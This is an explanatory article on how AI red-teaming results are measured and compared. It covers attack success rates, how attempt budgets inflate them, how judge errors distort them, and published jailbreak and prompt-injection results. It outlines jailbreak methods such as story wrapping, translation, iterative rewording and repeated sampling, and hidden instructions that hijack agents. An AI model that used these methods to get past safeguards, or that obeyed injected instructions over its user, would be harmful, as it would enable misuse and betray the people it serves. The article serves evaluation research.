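# Comparing AI red-teaming results across models and over time

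## What red-teaming is and why its results are compared

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, traces the term from military exercises to computer security, where it refers to simulated attacks on networks and software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a distinctive branch of that security work because AI systems fail in new ways and often contain bugs that nobody can patch. The attackers may be people, other AI models or both. They may try to get the system to help with a weapon or to reproduce copyrighted text that it has memorised.

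Red-teaming results used to be mostly qualitative, consisting of a list of weaknesses and the inputs that exposed them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards numerical results, which people now use to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a fix has worked.

### One test, step by step

Most of these numbers come from jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a system comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak test starts with a goal, a forbidden outcome that the attacker tries to obtain, usually stated as a plain harmful request. One goal in the literature is to get guidance on creating a phishing website, a fake page that steals passwords. A chatbot will probably refuse if a user asks for this outright, so the attacker changes the wording, perhaps by wrapping the request in a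 story or translating it into a language with little text online. The attacker then sends the new version to the target system, which is the model under test together with any filters, instructions and settings around it. A judge (a person, a simple rule or another AI model) decides whether the system's response counts as a success for the attacker. The tester repeats this for every goal on a list. If the judge marks 12 of 50 goals as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 24%.

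The name is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an ASR usually gives the share of goals the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. An attacker who fails nine times on one goal and succeeds on the tenth try gets full credit for that goal. In the usual formula, given in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), each goal scores 1 if the judge accepts at least one of up to K responses and 0 if it accepts none, and the ASR is the average over all goals. Increasing K, the attempt budget, can raise the ASR with no change in the model.

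CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a real example. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models for the US government. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. One of CAISI's tests consists of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each request has an openly malicious purpose, since many security tasks also have honest uses. CAISI gave each model the requests first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks was most effective on that model. It reported the share of responses that AI graders found fully compliant. It also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained, because a jailbroken model may answer without giving anything useful. The most effective jailbreak for GLM-5.2 tended to reduce the relevant detail in its responses.

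Testers also compute success rates for prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or calendar event, to divert the agent from its user's task.

### Proving a flaw and measuring vulnerability

A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) released in November 2026, provides this kind of proof. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes the test design, based on GAO's summary. GAO chose the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. In covert tests, all four produced plans that GAO considers feasible, each in under 12 hours.

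So the safeguards of leading products can fail on very grave requests, but the results don't show which product is safest. GAO's summary labels the platforms A to D without naming them. Knowing the names would not help much, because a platform given the bombing scenario had no task in common with one given the grid scenario, and all four failed.

One successful attack is not enough to measure how vulnerable a system is. Nguyen and colleagues note that it does not show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. A failure to find anything is even harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that risks may still be high when a red team identifies none, because bugs often escape notice, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

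The two uses also call for different methods. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main objective of existing practice is coverage, a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". A team with that aim benefits from following odd leads and dropping a line of attack once it has produced an example. But its count of successes will then depend partly on where its members chose to look, and a second team with different hunches could report a very different count for the same system.

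### Who compares results, and for what decisions

Developers compare models before releasing them. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base major release decisions partly on model evaluations, and that developers' safety frameworks commonly require further analysis once safeguards are in place, often using red-teaming as an input. Some companies define the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. A developer using this definition needs to know how other models behave as well as its own.

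Buyers want help choosing a model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index for users and decision-makers on December 1, 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced that CAISI would support AI evaluation in US federal procurement. The General Services Administration (GSA) says the work will produce clearer and more consistent ways to test AI systems before agencies use them. The work covers AI testing in general, not only red-teaming.

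Many published rankings come from outside evaluators. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. Its chemical misuse benchmark covers 54 models and gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it listed 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

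For regulators, a comparison can determine whether a duty applies. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires independent external evaluation, but a provider is exempt if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers also need not publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". A weak comparison could therefore exempt a model from scrutiny that would have revealed the comparison's flaws.

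These organisations report results in different units, so a number from one table cannot sensibly be compared with a number from another. FAR.AI reports a price, and Gray Swan reports a probability for a single attempt. Artificial Analysis combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving the refusals more weight. Working out whether the numbers within a single table are comparable is harder.

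### When two success rates can be compared

An early workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), argued that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. The fuller 2026 paper, by six Microsoft employees, examines when such comparisons are sound. It uses tools from statistics and from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify things they cannot measure directly, such as democracy or the health of an economy.

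In 2025 NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive claim, because it is about particular requests and responses. NIST also concluded that DeepSeek's models are far more susceptible to jailbreaking, which is an inference about requests and occasions outside the test. Calling one model safer on that basis is an evaluative claim, which also assumes that the quantity being measured is a good indicator of safety. The 86-point gap is unlikely to be sampling noise, but its size cannot show that the test measured the right thing.

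In the paper, an ASR is an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model, which has three parts. Each part is an ideal, and a real test uses a cruder substitute.

| Part of the threat model | What it specifies | What a real test uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria (s) | Exactly which responses count as the behaviour to prevent | A judge, who makes mistakes |
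| Goal distribution (𝒟) | Which harmful requests matter, and in what proportions | A finite list of requests |
| Conditions (C) | The attacker's constraints, resources, information and access | The attacks, attempts and settings that the testers ran |

In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the quantity to estimate is

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1],

where P is a random goal from 𝒟 and R is the system's response when an attacker pursues that goal under the conditions C. The tester never observes α. The tester sees only the ASR, the average of the judge's verdicts over the goals on the list. People who say they are comparing two ASRs are really using them as evidence about two values of α, and Chouldechova and colleagues hold that the comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions: conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

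Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. The paper explains this with a clinical trial. Suppose that 40% of patients on standard care are alive after three years, and 65% of those on a new treatment. That looks like good news for the treatment, subject to the usual checks for chance and side effects. But if the 65% refers to survival after two years, the comparison is worthless, because the patients on the new treatment have had one less year in which to die. A larger trial or a narrower confidence interval would not fix this, since both numbers could be accurate and still measure different things. No competent medical journal would accept such a comparison, but the paper finds similar ones often in red-teaming, for instance where one attack gets a single try per goal and another gets hundreds.

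Goals can differ in the same way. Evaluators often report that a model is weaker on, say, adult content than on hate speech, but nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests across subjects, so one set may be much harder for the model than the other. The comparison works if evaluators draw both sets from the requests users actually send to the deployed system. The two rates then show how often the system misbehaves on each subject in ordinary use, but not whether it is inherently more vulnerable on one of them.

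Test conditions matter as much. The make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome significantly, according to Bengio and colleagues. The choice of what to attack can also change it. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers because it reasons that a motivated misuser would do so. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers while testing US models with their public safeguards switched on, and it cautions that Z.ai's own service might give different results. This approach is a coherent way to assess what a determined attacker would face, but it cannot show which developer did better at training its model to refuse. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters would also need a different test.

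Measurement validity means that each ASR is a sound estimate of its α. The judge is an obvious source of problems, since a judge that errs more on one system's responses can make two equally safe systems look different. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the judges in common use also encode different definitions of success. A definition can also be exact but useless, like Chouldechova and colleagues' hypothetical one that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe.

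The list of goals can also be flawed. The paper re-examines a large evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues that used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Even with no jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. The wording of the requests suggests that they were not very harmful, rather than that the models were very unsafe. One, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, where Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models, only one of the ten requests would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

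The paper argues that running an identical test on both systems is neither enough for a fair comparison nor always necessary. An intelligence test in English gives every child the same questions, but it mismeasures children who do not speak English. Conversely, a fair check for toxic speech in Canada has to use different material in English and French, under one shared definition of toxicity.

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red-teaming that produces rates somebody might want to compare. Much red-teaming does not produce such rates, nor should it. Its purpose is often what they call an "existence proof", which means finding examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. They cite Anthropic, which has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative testing. Such work needs no goal distribution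 or attempt budget, but it still needs a success criterion. For example, GAO's finding about the four platforms depends on what GAO accepted as a feasible attack.

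## How the number of attempts changes the success rate

Language models generate text partly at random, so a chatbot that gets the same harmful request twice may refuse once and comply once. An attacker can exploit this randomness by repeating the request. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so earlier failures make no difference to later tries. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and in every other case the attacker achieves the goal at least once:

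Pr[success within K attempts] = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises quickly with the number of attempts, even if the model is equally likely to refuse each one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues extend the example to 392 attempts and get 98%.

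A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, an attacker who collects 100 harmless responses to one goal has a 63% chance of being wrongly credited with a success.

The formula also shows why it matters whether an ASR is a share of goals or a share of attempts. VentureBeat describes a challenge involving the security firm Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attackers broke every model, yet the success rates ranged from only 1.47% to 6.49%. These results can both be true if the percentages are shares of attempts.

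Another problem with the share of attempts that succeed is that it depends on when the tester stops. For example, a tester might have ten goals and a budget of 50 attempts for each, where one goal succeeds every time and the other nine never do. If the tester uses the whole budget, they record 50 successes in 500 attempts, or 10%. If they move on to the next goal after the first success, they record one in 451, or about 0.2%. The share of goals achieved is 10% in both cases.

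### Why the average is not enough

Real goals differ in difficulty, so each has its own probability p of success per attempt. The ASR at K attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over all goals, and the average p alone is not enough to calculate it.

In one imaginary system, every goal has p = 0.04, so the ASR is 4% with one attempt and 87% with 50. In another, a tenth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, so the ASR is 10% with either one attempt or 50. The first looks safer in a single-attempt test and far more dangerous in a 50-attempt test, and both tests are accurate. A company worried about casual misuse could reasonably prefer the first system, while one worried about a persistent attacker should prefer the second.

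These two systems are the extreme cases. If attempts are independent and the average single-attempt rate is m, the rate after K attempts is at least m and at most 1 − (1 − m)^K. It reaches the upper limit only when all goals are equally hard. Otherwise, the attacker wastes some of the extra attempts on easy goals that it would have achieved anyway.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in a real model. They gave 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.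 These changes cancelled out in the average, but even a small chance per try can give an attacker at least one success in 49 tries.

### Published comparisons with unequal budgets

The same researchers examined a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreaking method with an established one. The new method left each request unchanged and varied the settings under which the model generated text. It took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. The established method searched automatically for a string of characters to add to the request. It ran for 500 steps but produced only one response for the judge.

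The new method scored 0.89 on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and the old one scored 0.31, so Huang and colleagues concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues see the same mismatch here as in their clinical trial example. A fairer comparison would have counted the older method's results from 392 of its 500 steps. The new method might still have scored higher, but we can't tell from the published figures.

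They then tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' evaluation to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for this model with a single response to each plain request, and 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

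The 83% and 88% come from different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Even so, much of a sophisticated jailbreak's apparent advantage may come from the extra tries. When people propose a new jailbreak and count the best of many tries, Chouldechova and colleagues want them to show that it beats plain repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, found a similar effect in October 2026. They put 50 harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. None succeeded with one response each. With 100 responses each, half to all of them succeeded, depending on the judge, though an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The researchers hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.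 They don't claim more than that because some of the additional "successes" could be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as harmful.

In another experiment, they changed how many responses two jailbreaks could get from Vicuna, also an open-weight model. One jailbreak wraps the request in a fictional story, and the other rewords it repeatedly. At first, the story attack got one response per goal, while the rewording attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses. The success rate was 64% for rewording and 32% for the story attack. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, rewording fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%.

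Most of that swing came from the rewording attack, which Nguyen and colleagues had limited to fewer responses and one search instead of five. Each rewording builds on the one before, so a single search that starts badly has no others to make up for it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much the rates vary by chance. It does show that a ranking of attacks can depend on the budget each attack is given.

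### Testing the formula on Claude Opus 4.5

These experiments used small, old models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in November 2025, gives results for several numbers of attempts. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release.) According to Anthropic, Gray Swan tested the model with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks that expert red-teamers devised in an online arena and that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat labels these as coding results, but Anthropic's coding test was separate and had much lower rates.

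If every goal had the same 4.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, the formula would predict a success rate of about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The first figure is a little high, and the second is far too high, since every attack had still failed on more than a third of the goals after 100 attempts. Either the goals differ in difficulty or the attempts are not independent.

The reported figures are very close to what would result if 37% of the goals never succeeded and each of the others had about a 7.5% chance of success per attempt.

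| Attempts per goal | Reported | If all goals are equally hard | If 37% of goals never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Three averages are compatible with many explanations, so the close fit does not prove that the pattern is real. For example, attacks from one collection may resemble each other, so that if the first fails on a goal, the next few probably will too. If 37% of the goals really are out of reach, the success rate will stay at 63% even after 1,000 attempts, but if the attacks were merely too similar, different ones could raise it. A record of successes for each goal would help distinguish these explanations.

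In the coding test, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its prompt injections based on what works. When Opus 4.5 reasoned at length before acting, the success rate was 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. In its standard mode, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. The formula, which assumes equal difficulty and independent attempts, gives about 45% and 75% at 200 attempts. An attacker that learns from its failures ought to exceed those rates, but Shade fell far below them, so uneven difficulty is the more likely explanation in this test.

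The number of attempts also affects how large an improvement appears, so a company could choose which figure to advertise without misreporting anything. In the same coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, had attack success rates of 17.7% at one attempt and 70.0% at 200 when it reasoned at length. VentureBeat credits Opus 4.5 with a roughly sevenfold improvement, which is correct at 200 attempts, but at one attempt the improvement is nearly sixtyfold. In percentage points, the improvement is larger at 200 attempts (about 60 points) than at one (about 17 points).

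Making many attempts at each scenario does not make up for testing few scenarios. Anthropic also tested the models on operating a computer through its screen, with and without added safeguards. For Sonnet 4.5 in standard mode, the single-attempt success rate fell from 28.4% to 18.9% with the safeguards, but the rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The safeguards are unlikely to have helped the attacker. Every 200-attempt percentage in Anthropic's table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, the increase means that attacks succeeded in one more scenario.

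### How developers report attempts

Anthropic has continued to publish results for repeated attempts, but the number of attempts allowed has changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That 2.0% is not comparable to the 63% for Opus 4.5, which comes from a different benchmark that allowed 100 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model's results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation reported, but this claim holds only for the numbers of attempts used in those evaluations.

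VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* explains that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives both the share of attempts to hijack a browser agent that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. The 31.5% in the headline is the share of attempts, so the share of scenarios must be at least as high. With safeguards on, the share of attempts that succeeded fell to 0.5%.

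No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios are a random sample of those an agent might encounter, it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. An attacker with a larger budget than the testers had might also do better.

Success rates in browser tests also depend on which attacks are counted. In the Opus 4.5 evaluation, Anthropic divided successes by the number of attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the page with the hidden instructions. Dividing by all the attacks would have made a model look safer for failing to reach that page.

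OpenAI has tended to publish a single score. For GPT-5.2, its system card reports the share of responses that were not unsafe on a set of jailbreak tests. OpenAI made this set deliberately hard by removing examples that all its models consistently handled safely. VentureBeat notes that the card also has prompt-injection scores but does not show how they change with repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, the features that link the model to outside services. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 describes improvements over earlier models but gives no absolute success rates or results for persistent attackers.

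A success rate measured with one attempt per request leaves a wide range of possible rates at ten attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each figure comes from one response per request, 8.5% of the requests got past Astra and 41% got past Sol. With ten independent attempts per request, the share that gets through at least once could be anywhere from 8.5% to 59% for Astra and from 41% to more than 99% for Sol. Astra is probably still more robust, but the ranges overlap, so results at ten attempts would be needed to confirm it.

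### Alternatives to a single rate

The relevant number of attempts depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a state that tries thousands of variations on one target. A single-attempt success rate suits the first case but is close to useless for the second. Deployed systems can also respond to repeated attempts. OpenAI says it looks for abuse after the fact, has improved how its safeguards use context from other conversations, and is more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk. The hundredth attempt on such a system may be harder than the first. If so, a laboratory test that allows 100 attempts without penalty will overstate what an attacker can do from one account.

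Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve that shows the success rate at every budget. Curves for the two imaginary systems above would have exposed the reversal between them, because the lines cross. A curve need not require more testing than a test at the largest budget if the tester logs every response in order, since the log then includes the results for smaller budgets. Without such logs, these results often can't be recovered afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier ones was not detailed enough to reanalyse.

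The curve has to include numbers of attempts at which the models' results differ. With one attempt, the attack success rate may be close to zero for several strong models. With a very large number of attempts, attacks will eventually achieve every goal that has any chance of success, and the rate may be close to 100% for all the models.

Another option is to report how many queries an attacker needs for a first success. If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the average is 1/p, or 100 queries when p = 0.01. When an attacker doesn't achieve a goal during the test, researchers know only the minimum number of queries it needs. Leaving those goals out would make a robust system look weak, since only its easiest goals would count. The median over all goals avoids this problem as long as the attacker achieves more than half of them, which may not happen on the strongest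 models.

Money is closer to what limits many attackers, and it can include the cost of other AI models used in the attack. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses it for this purpose. But prices change for commercial reasons. If a developer halves its price per query, its model becomes cheaper to jailbreak even though its safeguards are the same.

Researchers who compare attack methods sometimes try to match the amount of computation instead, since attacks that use the same number of responses can require very different amounts of it. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, the automated search for added characters ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates in each, so an attack that counts as a single response involved 128,000 candidates per goal. Matching computation would account for this difference, and it makes sense for an attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware. It works less well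 for comparing target systems. A large model needs more computation for each response than a small one, so with equal computation the large model would face fewer attempts and could look safer for that reason alone.

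## How judging errors distort comparisons

A success rate also depends on the judge, which can flag a harmless response or miss a harmful one. Evaluators have to define harm before they can count either kind of mistake.

### What counts as a violation

Some test sets are flawed before the judge sees a response because their requests don't clearly violate the policy being tested. In an appendix, Chouldechova and colleagues explain why only one of Chu and colleagues' ten political requests clearly breached OpenAI's policy. The policy prohibited performing or facilitating political campaigning, including producing material aimed at particular demographic groups. But eight of the ten requests begin with "can you" or "could you" and give few details of any campaign, so a model can reasonably treat them as questions about its abilities. When asked for persuasive phone scripts, Meta's Llama 3 produced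 a template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. When asked for a large number of campaign posts, it responded with a request for more information. It refused the one clearly forbidden request, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

A judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would give this model a high attack success rate even though its behaviour was mostly defensible. The right verdict can also change over time. OpenAI has revised the policy several times since Chu and colleagues' study, so a response that broke the rules in one year's test may be acceptable in the next.

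Testers also disagree about how fully a response must comply for an attack to count as successful. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the attack success rates that other researchers had published. One reason is that some studies count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to help, and others require the response to fulfil the harmful purpose.

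MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization is how much the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement is how much it helps someone carry it out. In nine of the benchmark's 11 hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions is therefore a violation, and so is one that endorses the crime without useful detail. In the other two categories, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

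The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated how willing the model was to comply, so they counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. That makes sense for studying whether safety training holds, but a tester who wants to know what an attacker could do might call the same code harmless.

### How errors enter the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes under a given definition. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags.

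Suppose that each goal gets one attempt and that a share α of the responses are truly harmful. The judge flags a fraction TPR of these. The remaining share, 1 − α, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of it. The reported rate will on average be the sum of the two:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable. Half of each system's responses are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. Even so, one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Only one pair of error rates for each system fits these figures:

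| | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.60 |

The judge's accuracy is the same on both systems because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together. In 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each system, the judge makes 40 mistakes. On System A, 24 of these are missed harmful responses, which lower the ASR, and 16 are false alarms, which raise it. On System B, 10 are misses and 30 are false alarms.

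If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the formula gives

difference in expected ASR = (TPR − FPR) × difference in α

As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, the safer system will still tend to score better, but the gap will look smaller than it is. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, a true difference of ten percentage points appears as six.

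Judges' errors do vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found that both of its judges often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Claude Haiku therefore looked safer under the first judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the second.

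Response length may also affect judging errors. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rates fell as target systems produced longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that extra text at the end usually makes a harmful answer harmless, and think it plausible that the judge's error rates change with length. If so, one model could look safer than another because its responses are longer.

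### Correcting for the judge's errors

If TPR and FPR are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for System B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

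The hard part is measuring the judge's error rates, which requires people to label a sample of responses using the same definition of harm that the judge is supposed to apply. The judge then labels the same sample. Its TPR is the share of responses people labelled harmful that it flags, and its FPR is the share they labelled harmless that it flags.

The human-labelled sample must contain enough harmful and harmless responses, which is difficult when a system rarely produces harmful ones. If 2% of its responses are harmful, a random sample of 500 will include only about ten harmful ones, too few for a useful estimate of the judge's true positive rate (TPR). Labelling only the responses that the judge flagged would be cheaper, but it wouldn't show how many harmful responses the judge missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected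 rate and a method of allocating the human labels to narrow that interval.

Measuring the error rates once and using them for every model can make a comparison less accurate. In the example above, averaging the two systems' error rates gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. Correcting with these averages changes 0.46 to 0.38 and 0.60 to 0.62. This widens the apparent gap from 14 points to 23, even though the two systems are equally vulnerable.

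Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, though from exam questions rather than safety tests. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

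The intervals are so wide because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. An error of one point in the ASR becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.6, and ten points when J is 0.1. In Fiedler's biology test, J was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much more often the judge flags responses in the full test than in that sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero, so the estimate rests mainly on the human labels. On the biology questions, this method put the right model ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high. It also needs a separate labelled sample for each model, so a developer that releases models every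 few months would have to keep paying for new labels.

The correction applies to individual responses. If a goal counts as achieved when the judge flags any one of many attempts, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of attempts. Testers have to correct for that separately or have people check the flagged responses.

### Keyword, classifier and rubric judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared three common kinds of judge in their test of eight attacks on three small models. The simplest counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, gave each response a risk score.

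The third was Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which followed a rubric called StrongREJECT. Under this rubric, the judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. For other responses, the published method adds the two ratings and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a success, which on that scale requires the two ratings to add up to at least seven out of ten.

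The judges disagreed most about an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online. Across 50 requests and three models, the keyword judge counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the rubric judge 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword judge and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge.

To find out why, the researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently taking translation as its task. These responses passed the keyword test because they contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker nothing except the original question.

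Rubric judges are not always stricter than other judges. For the story attack, the classifier found no successes, while the rubric judge found a success rate of 37.3%. For an attack based on persuasion techniques, the classifier's figure was 6.7% and the rubric judge's was 52.7%, the highest it gave to any attack. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive versions of the requests and assessed the results. The researchers had no independent human labels, so they could not say which judge was right in each case.

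The choice of judge mattered less for comparing the models. Vicuna had the highest overall success rate under all three judges. This is mildly reassuring, but it was not a hard test because there were only three models, one of them much weaker than the others.

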